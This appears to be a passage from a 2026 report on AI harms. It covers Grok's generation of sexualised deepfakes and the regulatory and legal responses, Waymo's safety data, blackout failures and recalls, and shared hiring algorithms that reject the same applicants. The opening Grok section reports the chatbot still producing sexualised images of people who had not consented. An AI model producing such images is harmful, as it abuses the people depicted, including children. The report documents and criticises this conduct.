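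The restrictions did not end the abuse on X. Fontana and colleagues collected public conversations between 19 February and 27 March, after both measures were in place. In 50,041 of these, Grok had produced an image that the researchers could still retrieve, and about 3% of those conversations contained a confirmed case. An AI model flagged suspicious conversations, and one person reviewed all the flagged ones. The 3% is not comparable with CCDH's 65%, because it covers only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled. The study has no figures from before the restrictions, but it does show that paying customers could still get such images.

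Both the users and the company are responsible, but the company could restrict everyone's access at once. Determined abusers are harder to stop. Fontana and colleagues cite a study that found activity on three forums dedicated to sexual deepfakes did not fall after a new American law took effect. But many of the people making such images on X might never have looked for such a forum.

### What governments and courts have done

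Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok in January. Other governments opened investigations, but neither of the two most closely watched in Europe had led to a final decision by early December.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating X on 12 January. In February it concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that British law limits what Ofcom can do about standalone chatbots, where AI Forensics found the most explicit images. In October Ofcom set aside the questions about children's access to pornography for now, to concentrate on whether X had protected people from illegal content. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet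 Unlimited Company* (2026). Grok was still producing sexualised images when users said that the subjects had not consented, according to Reuters findings reported in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Europe needs to enforce this law more than it needs new ones. X also refused a data request that Fontana and colleagues made under the act, so they collected public posts through accounts they had set up.

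In the United States, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under consumer protection law, which the states suing OpenAI also rely on. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users, misled the public about the January restrictions, and made abuse profitable by charging for it, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). The AI company, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that such images have "no place on X or in Grok" and that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. Victims have also brought their own cases. Hutchinson's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (2026) reports that several plaintiffs allege Grok created naked images from photographs taken of them as children.

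The most direct new law is a European Union ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies may no longer offer AI systems in the EU for making child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. They must also build in safeguards, such as software that detects abuse (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular websites for undressing people with AI were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban took effect.

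The ban may also miss many of the images that caused the outcry. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* that the ban's rule on adults covers realistic depictions of a person's intimate parts or of the person in sexually explicit activity. A fake picture of a woman in a bikini might show neither.

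## Waymo's robotaxis and the San Francisco power cut

Nobody has measured how much of the harm linked to chatbots or to Grok would have happened without them. Robotaxis are easier to judge because American authorities already record how far people drive and how often they crash. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, carries paying passengers in driverless cars. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put Waymo's fleet at 4,488 vehicles in November.

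### Waymo's own figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety page, Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The first two rows of the table are calculated from Waymo's percentages.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
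|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

These figures include crashes that were another driver's fault. That probably explains why rear-end collisions fell least, since a robotaxi can avoid hitting the car in front more easily than it can avoid being hit from behind.

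Waymo built the human baseline from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for them. It then gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. It could not adjust for the time of day or compare its cars with human taxi drivers. The baseline also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it does not show how Waymo's cars compare with a sober, attentive driver.

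Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. They found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so the age of human drivers' cars explains little of the difference.

### What independent researchers found

Waymo chose these methods, but outsiders can check the crashes because companies must report them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The most thorough check is by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers reports from 2021 to 2024. Companies then had to report even trivial contact, so the researchers read each description and counted only crashes they judged a reasonable person would have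 reported to the police. They found 64 in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06.

These judgements were subjective. Of all the incidents the researchers considered too minor to count, 16% showed some sign of police involvement. If the same share of Waymo's minor driverless incidents belonged in the count, its rate would still be about 44% below the human rate.

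The results for San Francisco differ most. Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes there, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Part of the gap arises because the 35% figure isn't limited to injury crashes, which were 76% lower in the IIHS data. The human baselines also differ. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles where its cars go, while Teoh and colleagues used 1.27, the rate for a much wider area that includes Oakland. Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes explains at most about 40% of that difference, and much of the rest presumably reflects the danger of driving in the dense centre.

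Waymo's baseline matches its routes better, but it also depends more on adjustments. By Waymo's own count, its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, which is still 47% below the lower human figure. This comparison is unfavourable to Waymo, because its count includes injuries too slight to be reported to the police.

Another dispute is over empty cars, since nobody can be hurt inside one and the Waymo had no passengers in 31 of the 64 crashes. Jang (2026) measured this effect in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, using crashes from several driverless car companies. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of comparable human ones. The share was 44% when the driverless car had passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Jang compared only how bad the crashes were, not how often they happened. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether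 or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that set off an airbag were also 82% less common. This answers most of the objection, though it does not show exactly how many injuries the cars prevent when they are carrying passengers.

None of these results covers freeways or Waymo's competitors, which do not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. IIHS president David Harkey concluded that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers", but warned that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

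### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries because, it says, its cars have not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference from human drivers in deaths alone.

This takes so long because fatal crashes are rare. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one per 45 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers could easily drive 45 million miles without a fatal crash by luck. If the expected number of fatal crashes is *m*, the probability of having none is e^(−m), which falls to 5% when *m* is 3. A fleet therefore has to drive about 136 million miles (3 × 45.35 million) without a fatal crash before a researcher can conclude, with the usual 95% confidence, that its fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. If the fleet does have fatal crashes,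 it has to drive farther.

| Fleet's true rate of fatal crashes | Expected from human drivers | Fleet's crashes | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 0 | 136 million |
| Half the human rate | 12 | 6 | 540 million |
| 20% below the human rate | 70 | 56 | 3.2 billion |

These distances assume that the number of crashes is exactly as expected. Waymo has driven twice the distance in the first row, but one fatal crash would raise the required distance to 215 million miles, and two would raise it to 286 million, more than Waymo had driven by June. The national death rate, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, is lower than the IIHS rate, partly because IIHS counted every vehicle in a fatal crash. Using the national rate would make all the distances longer.

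A hundred test cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need 27 years to cover even the distance in the first row. Waymo had driven just over 220 million miles by March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), so it was adding about 200 million a year. At that pace it would cover the distance in the last row in 16 years. Wide deployment is the only practical way to learn how often these cars kill people, so the public has to share the road with them before anyone knows. Researchers can detect a problem sooner from injuries, which are more common than deaths. If Waymo's cars were causing as many minor and serious injuries as human drivers, researchers would have noticed years ago.

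Waymo's 271.3 million miles also combine many versions of its software, and a new version can contain a new fault that pre-release tests missed.

### The power cut of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymos stopped at the lights with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of an intersection and forced drivers to swerve around them.

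Waymo's cars were already programmed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But when a car's software has low confidence in a choice, it can request confirmation from Waymo's remote staff, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for a response added to the congestion.

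A backlog like this can appear suddenly. Suppose that remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute and that the cars normally send 40, so nobody waits. If a power cut triples the requests to 120, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After an hour 1,200 requests are waiting, and a car that asks now will sit in the road for 12 minutes. (These numbers are invented; Waymo did not publish its own.)

The mayor, Daniel Lurie, called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the streets immediately. Waymo suspended the service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It resumed the service the next day. Lurie said the company had been understanding but needed to be "more proactive", according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*.

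Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had few cars, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It began updating the whole fleet with information about regional outages, so that cars could more decisively cross intersections where the traffic lights were out. It also promised to revise its emergency plans with the city.

Critics thought the company should have prepared for this. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported renewed calls for stricter regulation. One critic suggested that regulators would be derelict not to act when a company mishandles its response to a blackout. Waymo's own explanation supports the critics. The company knew that its cars requested help at dark signals, that its fleet had grown, and that a citywide power cut would darken many signals at once.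 It could have predicted a surge in requests from these facts. In the company's defence, it is sensible for a single car to stop and request help when it is uncertain, and this became a problem only because many cars did it at once.

Waymo's crash statistics reflect almost none of this, because the company's comparison includes only collisions in which something touched its vehicle. It leaves out a car blocking a street, and it would also leave out a collision between two other drivers swerving around a stalled Waymo.

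### The mathematics of correlated failure

Suppose a company runs *N* cars and each has a probability *p* of failing on a given day. The average number of failures is *Np*, whether or not the failures are connected. The connection affects how far a day can stray from the average, which statisticians measure with the variance:

**variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]**

Here ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between any two cars' failures. It is 0 if the cars fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent cars. The part inside grows with the fleet, because each car can fail together with any of the *N* − 1 others.

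In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each have a 0.001 probability of failing on a given day, an average of one car fails per day. If the cars fail independently, the variance is 0.999 and the standard deviation is about 1. If the correlation between any two cars' failures (ρ) is 0.1, the variance is 0.999 × 100.9, or about 101, and the standard deviation is about 10.

Many patterns of failure would produce a correlation of 0.1. In the simplest, no car fails on 99 days out of 100, but on the remaining day a shared cause, such as a power cut, gives every car a 10% chance of failing. The table compares this pattern with independent failures.

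| 1,000 cars | Independent failures | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 10 |
| Days with no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Days with ten or more failures | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 100 |

Three or four times a year, about 100 cars in the correlated fleet would stall together, whereas the independent fleet would have ten or more failures in a day only about once in 25,000 years. A hundred stalled cars on the day the traffic lights fail could hold up fire engines and ambulances. Even so, an observer who visited on a random day would probably think the correlated fleet was more reliable.

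The difference between the two fleets grows with their size. With 10,000 cars, both average ten failures a day. The independent fleet's standard deviation rises only to about 3, so its daily failures vary less relative to the average. The correlated fleet's rises to 100, and on its bad days about 1,000 cars stall. A fleet with a good average can therefore still have rare, very bad days, which get worse as the company expands. The same arithmetic applies to employers who screen applicants with the same software, since a shared error can lead all of them to reject the same person.

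### Faults across the whole fleet

Waymo's recalls since the power cut, and one just before it, show that its cars share faults because they all run similar software. In its filings, the company usually estimates that 100% of the recalled vehicles have the defect.

In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. Cars would stop correctly for a school bus with flashing red lights, then calculate that they were in its way and drive on while children might still be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 3,067 affected vehicles and 12 police citations, but no collisions. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the filing does not give that rate, so it is unclear whether the cars were worse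 than human drivers.

In April 2026, an empty Waymo slowed for a flooded road but still drove into it. That single event led to a recall of 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), though on the same day Waymo restricted where its whole fleet could drive.

Waymo has found it harder to fix how its cars handle closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 occasions in April and May when a Waymo drove into a freeway construction zone. All 13 fell on three days, with five in Phoenix on one day and seven around San Francisco on another, which is what one would expect of correlated failures. Waymo updated its software in June and returned to freeways. Rivers reports that its cars were involved in 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways,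 calling its driverless operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo says none of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury. The favourable crash figures cover only ordinary streets, so they do not support its case on freeways.

Shared software also lets a company correct every car quickly, though the correction may not work. Waymo installed its school bus fix across the fleet in 12 days. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix had failed, because most of the reported violations came after Waymo had installed it. Federal investigators are also looking into a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

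### How many people fear self-driving cars

The American Automobile Association (AAA) has asked drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. In 2017, 78% said yes (Fortune, 2017). The share had fallen to 55% by 2022, then rose to 68% in 2023 and was 66% in 2024 (Telematics Wire, *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*). In 2025 it was about 60%, and only 13% said they would trust such a car (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). In the same survey, 53% said they would not hail a robotaxi (F&I Magazine).

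Waymo's safety record does not explain these changes. Its cars drove fewer than 100,000 driverless miles in 2020 and tens of millions in 2024, with far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, yet more people were afraid in 2024 than in 2022. Fear jumped in 2023, when Pew's measure of general concern about AI also rose, so how people felt about AI may have mattered more than anything the cars did. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that comfort with fully automated robotaxis declined over the period and that malfunction was the most common worry.

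Individual accidents may also have had a large effect. Teoh and colleagues point to two that damaged public confidence and ended whole programmes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a car from Cruise, then a Waymo competitor, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

For a passenger, the fear is out of proportion to the risk. On a five-mile trip in one of Waymo's cities, a Waymo has about a one in 300,000 chance of being in a crash that injures anyone, compared with about one in 53,000 for a human driver on Waymo's baseline. Pedestrians, who never chose to take part, also seem to be safer around Waymos. But AAA asked about self-driving cars in general, and people who distrust a company that publishes no mileage aren't ignoring evidence.

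Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state road safety officials, complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect these cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. He also wants the public to judge the cars by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video", as Smart Cities Dive reported. This is good advice for someone deciding whether to take a ride, but a fire chief preparing for an earthquake needs to know what thousands of the cars will do at the same moment. The videos from 20 December are better evidence of that than data averaged over millions of miles.

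## Job applicants screened by the same software

Software that screens job applicants can lead many employers to reject the same person. This pattern of failure differs from the San Francisco power cut, which made many cars fail at the same moment. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, cite research showing that over 90% of American employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. Many buy them from the same few companies. By May 2023, over 60% of the Fortune 100 used a single vendor, HireVue.

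Suppose ten employers offer similar jobs, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a well-qualified applicant. If their errors are independent, all ten will reject that applicant about one time in ten million (0.2¹⁰). If they all use the same model, all ten will reject the applicant one time in five. The table shows what happens when 100,000 such people each apply to all ten employers, if different models err independently and each model serves an equal number of employers.

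| Models the ten employers use | Wrong rejections | Applicants whom all ten reject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 200,000 | 32 |
| 10 | 200,000 | 0.01 |

The failure rate is the same in every row, so an inspector who tested each employer separately would find no difference between the rows. With one model, the extreme case of algorithmic monoculture, 80,000 applicants are never wrongly rejected, compared with about 11,000 when there are ten models. But the remaining 20,000 are wrongly rejected by every employer.

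### When an arbitrary rule wrongs someone

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman examined the ethics of such screening in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They call a hiring rule arbitrary if it does not serve the employer's aims. A manager who interviews only people in purple shoelaces follows an arbitrary rule and will miss good workers. But Creel and Hellman argue that she has no duty to applicants to pursue her company's interests efficiently, so the people she rejects have no moral complaint against her. They make exceptions for racial and similar discrimination, and for employers who break a promise about how they will choose.

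Software can pick up such rules by accident. A model *overfits* when it learns coincidences in its training data that do not hold elsewhere. In one of Creel and Hellman's examples, the few people in the data who went to Williams College happen to have been terrible employees, so the model rejects everyone from Williams. A Williams graduate can find work elsewhere if only one employer uses this model, but loses access to much of working life if most employers do. Creel and Hellman think that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, which a coincidence in the data cannot provide. Even an accurate rule may not justify it, since the rule's only merit is that it helps the employer.

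It is hard to say who commits this wrong. Each employer is doing something that would be permissible on its own, and may not know what software its competitors use. Creel and Hellman therefore propose changing the system by preventing one company's algorithms from dominating a whole sector and having employers choose at random among models that perform about equally well. If one good model screens out Alice and another screens out Juan, random choice gives each of them a chance somewhere, with little or no loss of accuracy. It would not help someone whom all the good models screen out.

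### How a more accurate tool can make hiring worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared screening tool can lower the quality of the people hired, even when it is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces. Employers therefore can't assume that accepting some unfairness will get them better workers.

In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The recruiters make independent errors, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then take turns in random order, each hiring its highest-ranked candidate still available.

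An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Errors follow the Mallows model, one of the standard models that Kleinberg and Raghavan studied. In this model, the more pairs of candidates a ranking puts in the wrong order, the less likely that ranking is. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

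| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it and get 6.18, although they would have got 6.21 if both had kept their recruiters. When the firms share a ranking, the second to choose must take the next name on the list. If the algorithm underrates a good candidate, both firms miss that person, whereas a second recruiter might have noticed them.

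Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that two competing firms can both choose an algorithm more accurate than their recruiters and still make worse hires overall than if both had relied on recruiters. Such an algorithm exists for any level of recruiter accuracy if two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. The firm that hires second therefore does better with an independent, equally accurate ranking than by taking the next name on a shared list. The second condition is that this firm does better when the first firm has used a less accurate ranking, because better candidates remain.

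The Mallows model always meets these conditions, but some other assumptions about errors do not. In one common model, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in a case with 15 candidates, a firm did better sharing its competitor's ranking than using an equally accurate one of its own. The losses in the paper's examples are also small. One was about 4%, and in another, with three firms, the average value of a hire fell from 0.552 to 0.551. An algorithm much more accurate than the recruiters would cause no loss. The proof is a good reason not to assume that a better tool means better hiring for everyone, but it doesn't measure how much real employers lose.

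### Do different models make the same mistakes?

In the table of 100,000 applicants, using even two models cut the number shut out by four-fifths because the models erred independently. Real models may not err independently, particularly if their developers used similar materials.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to measure how far different systems' errors fall on the same people. The measure divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected by chance. If two employers each wrongly reject 20% of applicants and their errors are independent, both would wrongly reject the same 4%, which gives a score of 1. If they use identical software, both would wrongly reject the same 20%, which gives a score of 5.

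On three datasets used to study fairness, training models on the same data reliably made them fail the same people more often. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for racial groups. Results were mixed for models built on the same *foundation model*, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Training only a simple final step on top of the shared model produced more uniform failures than retraining the whole model.

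*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models, the kind that run chatbots, to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have matched a third of the time. In a separate collection of 349 models and 12,032 questions, models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

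Models from the same company were more likely to share errors. More accurate models were also more likely to share errors, even when different companies had built them. If this continues, employers who switch to the best available models will end up with fewer independent assessments of applicants, whichever company they buy from.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement, with models that got a question wrong choosing the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found signs that GPT and Claude models share confident errors, though the evidence came from only 46 questions.

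Students taking an exam also agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. These tests had no human comparison group, so they do not show that models agree on errors more than recruiters do. Kim and colleagues cite a study of creative tasks in which models' responses resembled each other much more than people's did, but judging a résumé is a different kind of task.

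Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They simulated employers who were all filling the same job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had picked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would have had no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% had none. If they had all used the same model, 75% would have had none. The 20% is not a measure of injustice, because some applicants were unsuitable for the job and employers ought to agree about them.

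The evidence that language models share errors is strong for exam questions, which have right answers to check against, but weaker for hiring, where people disagree about who the best candidate is.

### What happened to 3.4 million applicants

Shared errors matter to an applicant only if several employers act on them. The 2026 study by Bommasani and colleagues was the first to follow real applicants across employers that used the same vendor. The vendor, pymetrics, judged people by how they played online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people by how they played, and it recommended applicants who played like the employees. The records cover 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

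The software did not recommend 42% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections, because the average position drew 2,404 applications and recruiters could not have read them all. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the share would have been about 3%.

Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions. About 21 of them (4%) were turned down for all ten, which was again more than chance would predict. Most applicants (84%) applied only once, so they could not have been counted as rejected from several jobs.

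Two employers rarely screened an applicant with exactly the same model. More often, they used different models that gave similar weight to the same game results. Pymetrics kept those results for 330 days and did not let applicants retake the games in that time, so one bad session could hurt an applicant's chances at one employer after another for most of a year.

When pymetrics scored a random sample of 939 people with 495 of its models, each person passed at least 52 of them. But people don't apply for every kind of job. Bommasani and colleagues also simulated people applying for positions that had attracted applicants like them. These people needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

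Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants there who heard back from no company was close to what would be expected by chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess of applicants rejected everywhere may be specific to centralised software.

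This comparison is weaker than it seems. The economists designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that lead employers to agree about real people. Total rejection was also more common in their experiment. Of the applicants with four applications, 29% heard back from nobody, because the companies contacted only about a quarter of applicants. A callback is harder to get than a pass on a screening test, but the figures show that people can be shut out because employers are strict, as well as because employers make similar judgments.

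The harm of being shut out by shared software is only partly visible. Researchers have found that more applicants are rejected by every employer in their data than chance predicts, but they could not tell whether those applicants would have done the jobs well or whether they found work elsewhere. Individual cases also suggest harm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) recounts the story of Kyle Behm from *Weapons of Math Destruction*. After repeated rejections, Behm learned that the employers all used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to have marked him down for a mental health condition.

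### Mobley v. Workday

The largest legal test of such a complaint began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software. Mobley alleges that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

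A hundred rejections are not enough to show a common cause. If each application had a 2% chance of leading to an interview, about 13% of people who sent 100 would get none. The important question is what Workday's software did with the applications.

In May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age discrimination claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss claims against the company, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability.

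On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Rita Lin to reject those classes and break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says it "made none of the decisions", because recruiters at each employer chose whom to reject. It also argues that two companies built the three features at issue, using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. For the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, Workday says, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.

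Workday also offers a kind of baseline. In their declarations, the plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. To be a good argument, this would have to compare rates, because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. If the software cut an older applicant's chance of an interview from 4% to 2%, almost all of that person's applications would still fail at both kinds of employer.

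The number of applications that Workday's software rejected is unknown. The company says the proposed classes would include millions of applicants to thousands of openings at hundreds of employers over six years, but its filings do not include a count of rejections by the software. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's products. If Workday is right that each customer sets up the tools differently, these organisations are less of a monoculture than the total suggests. However, the pymetrics records show that separate models can still reject the same people.

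Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 and has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. If she breaks up the age group, its members would have to sue individually, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Many probably would not sue over a job they might not have got anyway. Even if the plaintiffs win, discrimination law only protects people from rejection on grounds such as race and age, so the Williams graduate in Creel and Hellman's example would have no claim, however many employers used the model.

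### Would separate recruiters be fairer?

Recruiters who have never used an algorithm can also reject the same people, because they want similar workers or share the same prejudices. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) accept this but point out that some employers are more biased than others, citing a finding that 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant who meets a biased recruiter at one firm may therefore get a fair hearing at another.

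Hedden and Raghavan make the most thorough case that shared software is less harmful than its critics think. (Raghavan also co-wrote the two-firm model above.) They argue that sharing an algorithm does not change the number of jobs. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will miss out whether the employers share one ranking or use 90 different ones. Rejection by one employer also doesn't mean rejection by all, because the runner-up for the first job may be the top remaining candidate for the next.

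This is a convincing reply to the claim that shared screening creates unemployment by itself. The ten employers in the opening example presumably hired somebody, so the applicants they wrongly rejected lost out to other people. But it still matters whether the same people lose every time, because a year without work does more damage to one person than a month does to each of twelve.

Hedden and Raghavan respond that any decent algorithm would consider new qualifications and recent performance, so its rankings would change. They also show that separate algorithms can leave the same person jobless year after year. Both points are sound in principle, but pymetrics' 330-day rule shows that a real vendor may not give people a prompt second chance.

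Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with 60 applicants and 30 jobs, and found that some applicants benefited when all employers used one model. The people who were hired got jobs they liked better, because the top candidates had more offers to choose from. Sending many applications also made less difference. With one model, someone who applied to 30 employers was about twice as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random. That is fairer to people who don't have time to send 30 applications, but it also makes persistence less useful to someone the model has underrated.

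Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of independent judgement more seriously. They suggest that employers could combine many algorithms into one, which would keep their variety within a shared system, but are unsure whether this is practical. In the Colombian law test, the majority vote did worse than the best model when the models shared their errors, which gives a reason for doubt.

They also argue that bias may be easier to find and remove in one shared system than in thousands of separate ones. The pymetrics study supports this, because the researchers could examine 4.2 million applications in one company's records. American regulators may investigate when a group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, well within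 that limit. When the researchers checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions fell outside the limit for Black applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants were for those positions.

This disparity was measured, so the evidence for it is better than the evidence that people are being shut out of work. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed. It is less clear how much of this was excess harm. The economists found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions in the experiment with invented applicants, but they compared otherwise similar applicants, which the pymetrics study could not do.

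An auditor could easily have missed the problem. Official guidance for New York City's law on hiring algorithms appears to tell auditors to combine a vendor's data from many employers, and the combined pymetrics figures looked acceptable. Bommasani and colleagues could look more closely only because pymetrics voluntarily shared its records and agreed to let them publish their findings. In the Workday case, the plaintiffs' expert had no age data to test a claim of age discrimination. A shared system is easier to audit only when the vendor keeps the necessary records and lets outsiders examine them job by job.

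## The fear of losing jobs to AI

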